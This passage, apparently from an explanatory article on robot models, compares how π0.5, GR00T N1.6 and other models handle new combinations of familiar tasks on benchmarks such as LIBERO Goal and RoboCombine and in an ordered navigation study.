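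On a real robot, by contrast, giving π0.5 one step at a time raised its mean progress from 0.05 to 0.77 on sequences with no overlap with the trained ones, even though the version given single steps had never trained on whole sequences. The long instruction was evidently the larger obstacle in that experiment. Mean progress and ordered success aren't directly comparable, but the contrasting results are a reason to repeat the diagnosis for each robot and set of tasks.

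### Current models on new combinations

Robot models in late 2026 can recombine familiar parts in some tests but almost completely fail to do so in others. Without a method designed for recombining parts, π0.5 scores 51% on the new LIBERO Goal combinations but under 2% in RoboCombine. It also scores near zero in Xu and colleagues' test with a different object, although the scenes come from the same family of benchmarks as LIBERO Goal. One possible reason for the difference is that the five LIBERO Goal combinations use only objects and targets the robot had handled in training, while a newly named object may be one it had never picked up.

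In one navigation study, the model that did best on familiar tasks wasn't the best at recombining them. Salimpour and Hazara fine-tuned five models to visit three objects in a stated order, such as the person, the cone and then the chair. GR00T N1.6 did well on the orders it had trained on but failed on new orders of the same objects. π0.5 did worse on the trained orders but could follow new ones, though it didn't always reach the last object. The other three failed on new orders. The paper reports only whether each model passed or failed, not success rates, so the results don't show how large the differences are.

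The unfinished runs may have a separate cause. None of the five models showed clear evidence of remembering where an object was once it left the camera's view. A robot that correctly turns towards the cone first may therefore lose track of the chair. If success requires all three visits, that run would count as evidence against recombination.
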